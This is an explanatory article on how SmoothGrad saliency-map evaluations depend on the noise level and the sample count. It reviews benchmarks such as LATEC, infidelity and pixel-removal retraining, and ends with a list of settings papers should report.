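|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, regular | 0.274 (50%) | 0.163 (24%) | 0.209 (22%) |
| ResNet-50, regular | 0.263 (43%) | 0.201 (19%) | 0.234 (19%) |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.280 (19%) | 0.215 (4%) | 0.243 (4%) |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.257 (24%) | 0.275 (3%) | 0.305 (3%) |

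For a regular network, two people who follow the 2017 advice on σ can get quite different scores for the same photo if they use different numbers of samples.

The localisation error varies the most, probably because these tests usually turn the map into a box and count the box as right or wrong. A small change in the map can then flip the result. For example, changing the width of the sliding patch by a single pixel left the maps of the regular networks almost the same, with an SSIM of 0.92 and 0.96, but the localisation error had a standard deviation of about a quarter of its mean.

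The insertion and deletion scores vary less, but by these measures SmoothGrad ranked pixels worse than a random ranking would. Its insertion score is below its deletion score for all four networks. A random ranking should give equal scores on average, because adding pixels in a random order is the reverse of removing them in a random order. The other methods scored higher on insertion than on deletion. LIME, for example, scored 0.722 on insertion and 0.180 on deletion for the regular ResNet-50.

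The likely cause is the sign of the gradient. Bansal's team scaled the SmoothGrad maps to run from −1 to 1, which ranks pixels with strongly negative derivatives below pixels that don't matter. Mehrpanah and colleagues' insertion and deletion tests had a similar problem. Ranking by absolute value could change these scores more than increasing the sample count from 50 to 800 did.

Averaging over a dataset hides most of this variation, because sampling errors differ at random from photo to photo and largely cancel. If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.039 for one photo shrinks to about 0.001 for the average of 1,735 photos. That average is precise enough for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how reliable the map for any one photo is.

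A change that affects all the maps in the same way doesn't cancel out when scores are averaged. Bansal and colleagues tested this with LIME, which divides the picture into small regions called superpixels. Changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the random seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of optimisation steps had 74 times the effect of changing the seed. The comparison didn't include SmoothGrad, but σ is the same kind of setting as the number of superpixels, since it changes what every map estimates. Repeating a benchmark with new seeds therefore can't show whether its result would hold at another σ.

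### Adding noise to other methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest benchmark considered here. LATEC scores 17 explanation methods on 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness (how little the map changes when the input changes slightly) and complexity (how hard the map is to take in). Klein's team chose each method's settings by eye for each dataset, to avoid biasing the numerical results.

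One benchmark tested three combinations of settings for each of three high-ranking methods on ImageNet. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The exception was the noise setting of Expected Gradients, the method that did best overall. Expected Gradients averages gradients at points between the input image and randomly chosen baseline images, and the software also adds Gaussian noise, much as SmoothGrad does. Changing the amount of noise significantly lowered complexity and raised the robustness scores.

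The other two methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, don't normally add noise, so the stability of their scores is no evidence about σ. The 1/σ stability limit also predicts higher robustness scores as σ increases, and extreme noise would make the maps very robust but useless.

Klein and colleagues also added SmoothGrad to the five top-ranked methods. The table shows three of the ten faithfulness measures and the average of all ten, with and without SmoothGrad. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the saliency of pixels and the change in the model's output when those pixels are removed.

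| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Insertion | Deletion | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.350 → 0.640 | 0.281 → 0.275 | 0.093 → 0.108 | 0.391 → 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.437 → 0.523 | 0.313 → 0.275 | 0.135 → 0.139 | 0.390 → 0.394 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.541 → 0.520 | 0.219 → 0.244 | 0.105 → 0.083 | 0.392 → 0.383 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.623 → 0.561 | 0.253 → 0.222 | 0.112 → 0.063 | 0.422 → 0.345 |
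| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.514 → 0.538 | 0.198 → 0.232 | 0.079 → 0.122 | 0.353 → 0.362 |

Even for a single method, smoothing can improve one measure and worsen another. For input × gradient, SmoothGrad nearly doubled the faithfulness estimate but slightly lowered the insertion score, so a report that used only one of these measures could show either a clear gain or a small loss.

The averages are inconclusive. DeepLIFT's average dropped the most, and about 70 percent of that drop came from one measure, infidelity, which fell from about 0.6 to below 0.1. Infidelity measures error, so lower is normally better. Unless the scores were reversed before averaging, DeepLIFT's average fell mainly because one of its results improved. Klein's team themselves warn elsewhere in the paper against averaging measures with different scales and meanings.

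They concluded that SmoothGrad brought no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness, and left it out of the main ranking. It did substantially lower complexity for three of the five methods, which they attributed to more localised maps. But they pointed out that all three complexity measures don't account for pixel position, so a low score doesn't show that the saliency is in one place. Zhou and colleagues had measured sparseness and found that SmoothGrad maps were less concentrated than vanilla gradient maps. The effect may depend on the method SmoothGrad is added to, or on σ and n.

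### Tests that resemble the method

A measure can favour maps from methods that work the way it does. Klein and colleagues saw this with occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time and records the drop in the model's output. Occlusion ranked high on region perturbation, a measure that also replaces whole patches, and low on measures that remove pixels in fine steps. If the patches are the same size and don't overlap, the method and the measure do practically the same thing.

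For SmoothGrad, infidelity can be just as close a match. This measure makes random changes to the picture and uses the map to predict the effect on the class score, by multiplying each pixel's change by its saliency and adding up the products. The infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction. Suppose the random changes are Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The best possible map is then the slope of the best linear fit to the noisy copies, which is exactly the smoothed gradient at σ = τ. For any other map:

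**infidelity = lowest possible infidelity + τ² × (squared distance between the map and the smoothed gradient at τ)**

Someone who chose σ by this measure would get back the test's τ, apart from sampling error. In the earlier example with two ripples, the best explanation at x = 0.25 would be −0.27 under test noise of 0.01 and 0.95 under test noise of 0.2. The match isn't exact for versions of infidelity that blank out patches instead of adding noise.

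The measure is still valid for testing how the score responds to random noise of 10 percent, and SmoothGrad at 10 percent is the right linear answer to that question. But its good result is not independent evidence that the map also shows, say, which part of the animal the network relies on.

### Choosing sigma by a score

Deletion blacks out pixels, which a network can process as a new object. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) therefore proposed a score that alters the picture far less. It starts from a picture in which an adversarial attack has moved every pixel value up or down by 1 on the 0–255 scale. It then restores the original values in order of saliency and measures the area under the class probability curve. A larger area is better because it means that restoring the top-ranked pixels quickly undoes the attack.

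Two sham maps, one made by an edge detector and one of random values, served as a check on the new score. A sound score should rank the random map last and the edge detector's map just above it. The new score did so in all 15 combinations of dataset and network. The deletion score ranked the random map last in only 2 of the 15, and on average it rated that map slightly better than Grad-CAM, a widely used method.

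Nieradzik's team then used both scores to choose σ for SmoothGrad from four values: 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The new score was best at 0.01, and the deletion score at 0.5. The team also judged the maps at 0.01 best by eye, and saw grid patterns in those at 0.25 and 0.5. They took the match between their visual judgment and the new score as a sign that the score works.

The argument is somewhat circular. They proposed the score to replace tuning by eye, which they said lacked scientific rigour, so agreement with visual judgement can't validate the score. They also argue, rightly, that a map should show the background if that's what the network uses, and a person can't tell by eye whether it is. The sham maps are better evidence for the score, but they don't test whether it can find the right σ.

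The design of the score also favours a small σ. Restoring one pixel changes the network's loss by roughly 1/255 times the size of that pixel's derivative. If the derivatives stayed constant during the test, it would be best to restore pixels in order of the vanilla gradient's absolute values. But the derivatives change because the test changes all the pixels, so a little smoothing may help. The published averages fit this account. On this score, SmoothGrad came first with 0.562 and the vanilla gradient second with 0.544, but on insertion into a blurred picture the vanilla gradient had the lowest score of the 14 real methods and SmoothGrad the third lowest.

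The amount of noise the four σ values represent depends on their unit. If σ is a fraction of the pixel range, the noise levels are 1, 10, 25 and 50 percent, and deletion selected far more noise than is usually recommended. If σ is in input units on normalised ImageNet photos, the levels are about 0.2, 2, 5 and 10.5 percent. In that case, deletion selected the only value within the usual 10 to 20 percent, and the supposedly best map had almost no smoothing.

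*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* tested SmoothGrad at noise levels from 1 to 30 percent, using a test in which the correct location is easier to define. Four photos of different classes are placed in a two-by-two grid, and a saliency map is computed for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive saliency that falls on the photo of that class, so an evenly spread map scores 0.25.

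The study applied SmoothGrad to integrated gradients and to input × gradient on two networks. In three of the four cases, SmoothGrad at its best noise level scored lower than a simple blur of the finished map. The exception was input × gradient on ResNet-18, where the blur didn't help. The study tuned both methods, trying several noise levels and several blur widths on the same kind of grid.

SmoothGrad was at a disadvantage in the sample count, which stayed at 15. Sampling error is as often positive as negative, and this score counts only the positive part, so the error adds saliency to all four photos and pulls the score towards 0.25. As an invented example, let s be the standard deviation of a single noisy gradient. Suppose the smoothed gradient is 0.1*s* at every pixel of the right photo and zero elsewhere, so that a perfect estimate would score 1. With normally distributed errors, the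 expected share is about:

| Sample count | Score |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 0.70 |

A blur cancels much of this error before the score discards the negative values, and it needs only one map. The comparison therefore shows that blurring makes better use of limited compute. It doesn't show that the blurred map is better than the smoothed gradient at the same noise level, because 15 samples may be too few to estimate the smoothed gradient accurately.

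A second test in the same study cuts the connections between the class score and the other three photos, so SmoothGrad's gradients for those photos are exactly zero for any σ and n. Blurring lets some saliency leak across the borders, which gives SmoothGrad an advantage on this test that it lacks on the first.

Tuning on the test score can make a method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the best score may be partly luck. If 30 noise levels were equally good and each measured score had an independent error of 0.01, the best of them would look about 0.02 better than it is. With thousands of maps the errors are usually smaller than that, and holding back some photos for the final comparison removes the problem. Second, tuning fits σ to whatever scores well on the test, such as sensitivity to tiny changes or coarse localization. New photos don't help with this, because the same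 σ would score well on them too. A second measure with a different design gives a better check.

### Removing pixels and retraining the network

The least favorable result for SmoothGrad comes from Hooker and colleagues, whose benchmark retrains the network after removing pixels. They retrained it to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar pictures. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each picture's pixels, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photos classified only 0.5 percent of the altered pictures correctly. Networks trained from scratch on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53 percent.

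The test has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels, from 10 to 90 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training pictures, five times over.
4. Measure the accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower it is, the better the map found the useful pixels.

A second version keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table gives the accuracy in percent on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species, and on Food101. With no pixels replaced, the networks reached 66.65 percent on Birdsnap and 84.54 percent on Food101.

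| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food101, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 37.24 | 68.13 |
| Vanilla gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 57.51 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 | 64.64 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 55.32 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 55.03 | 74.24 |

Hooker and colleagues concluded from the removal results that plain SmoothGrad is no better than a single gradient and often worse, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are far better than either. Squaring a single gradient without noise did only slightly better than a random ranking, so the large gain needs both the noise and the squaring.

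The columns for kept pixels show the opposite order. When only the top 10 percent of pixels were kept, accuracy was higher with SmoothGrad than with SmoothGrad-Squared, by 9 points on Birdsnap and 10 on Food101. Hooker's team put less weight on this version because the methods score closer together, but these gaps aren't small.

SmoothGrad may have done poorly in the removal test because its ranking is signed, not because it averages gradients. Removing the top 90 percent of a ranking leaves the bottom 10 percent. For SmoothGrad, keeping only the bottom tenth gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping only the top tenth, 65.02 against 64.64 percent on Birdsnap and 83.14 against 83.30 percent on Food101. This would be expected if the ranking puts large positive derivatives at the top and large negative ones at the bottom. Squaring moves both to the top. Ranking by the absolute value of the averaged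 gradient would test this explanation, because it keeps the averaging but removes the sign.

The layout of the selected pixels also affects the scores. Hooker's team noticed that squared maps tended to select whole objects for removal, while the others selected pixels scattered across the picture. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but it can't recover a missing object. When only a tenth of the pixels are kept, scattered pixels give a rough view of the entire object, while a compact block may show only part of it. A σ that concentrates the saliency in one block could therefore score better when the top pixels are removed and worse when they are kept, without any change in faithfulness.

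Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 samples for every SmoothGrad map in the benchmark. They attribute that number to the 2017 paper, although Smilkov and colleagues used 50 for their gazelle maps. Hooker and colleagues don't give σ, and they didn't vary either setting. More samples would make each average more precise but leave the strong negative values at the bottom, so they probably wouldn't fix the signed ranking.

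Changing σ could matter more. Without noise, plain SmoothGrad is the vanilla gradient, which is at 56.08 percent on Birdsnap, and SmoothGrad-Squared is the squared gradient, which is only slightly better than random. At the benchmark's σ, SmoothGrad is at 65.02 percent and SmoothGrad-Squared is at 12.40 percent. The gap between them therefore depends on the noise, but two noise levels aren't enough to show at which σ it appears or whether it disappears again at a higher one. The order of the two best methods is even less certain, since VarGrad came first on Birdsnap and SmoothGrad-Squared came first on Food101.

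The amount of computation required explains the lack of a sweep over σ and n. One set of maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 15 samples per image, takes about 19 million gradient evaluations. With five removal levels and five repetitions, each combination of σ and n takes 25 training runs per dataset, so testing five values of σ and three of n would take 375. Testing only the 90 percent removal level would cut this to 75 and still show whether the ranking of the methods holds.

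### What a paper should report

Missing settings remain a problem in newer work. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses an image generator to repaint the most salient patches to suit the model's second choice of class. A map scores well if the prediction changes to that class. On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in three standard tests, which delete pixels, blur them or replace them with the mean colour, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first in the repainting test.

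Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well on the standard tests because its saliency is scattered, and scattered changes make a picture look unnatural. They give neither σ nor n for SmoothGrad, so a reader can't tell whether the scatter is a property of the smoothed gradient or sampling error that more samples would remove. The repainting works in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which suits a coarse map like Grad-CAM better than a pixel-level one. In a study, 22 participants mostly preferred the map that the new test ranked first, but as with the gazelles in 2017, this preference doesn't show which map reflects the model.

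To make a SmoothGrad result reproducible, a paper needs to state:

- σ with its unit, the range of pixel values, and whether that range comes from the picture or from the input format
- the sample count n and the random seed
- whether the software clips noisy values, and if so, whether before or inside the part of the calculation that it differentiates
- whether the gradient is of the class score or the probability
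- whether the software squares the gradients before averaging, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute values
- how the experimenters chose σ and n, and on which pictures

The test's settings belong in the same list, especially the value that replaces a removed pixel and the size of any noise the test adds.

A small sweep would show whether a result depends on σ. Noise levels of 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent would cover the usually recommended range and some values on either side, with enough samples at each level to keep the sampling error similar. If SmoothGrad beats another method at every level, the exact σ matters little. If the ranking changes, researchers should report the level at which it changes and tune the other method as thoroughly as SmoothGrad. Reporting the spread of scores for a single photo over several seeds, alongside the dataset average, would help users judge how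 much to trust one map.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, also from 2025, does part of this. It states the noise level, what the percentage refers to and the sample count, and it includes a grid of maps made with a few values of each setting. Klein and colleagues published their 326,790 saliency maps along with the scores, so others can apply a new measure to the maps without recomputing them. Testing another σ would still require new maps.
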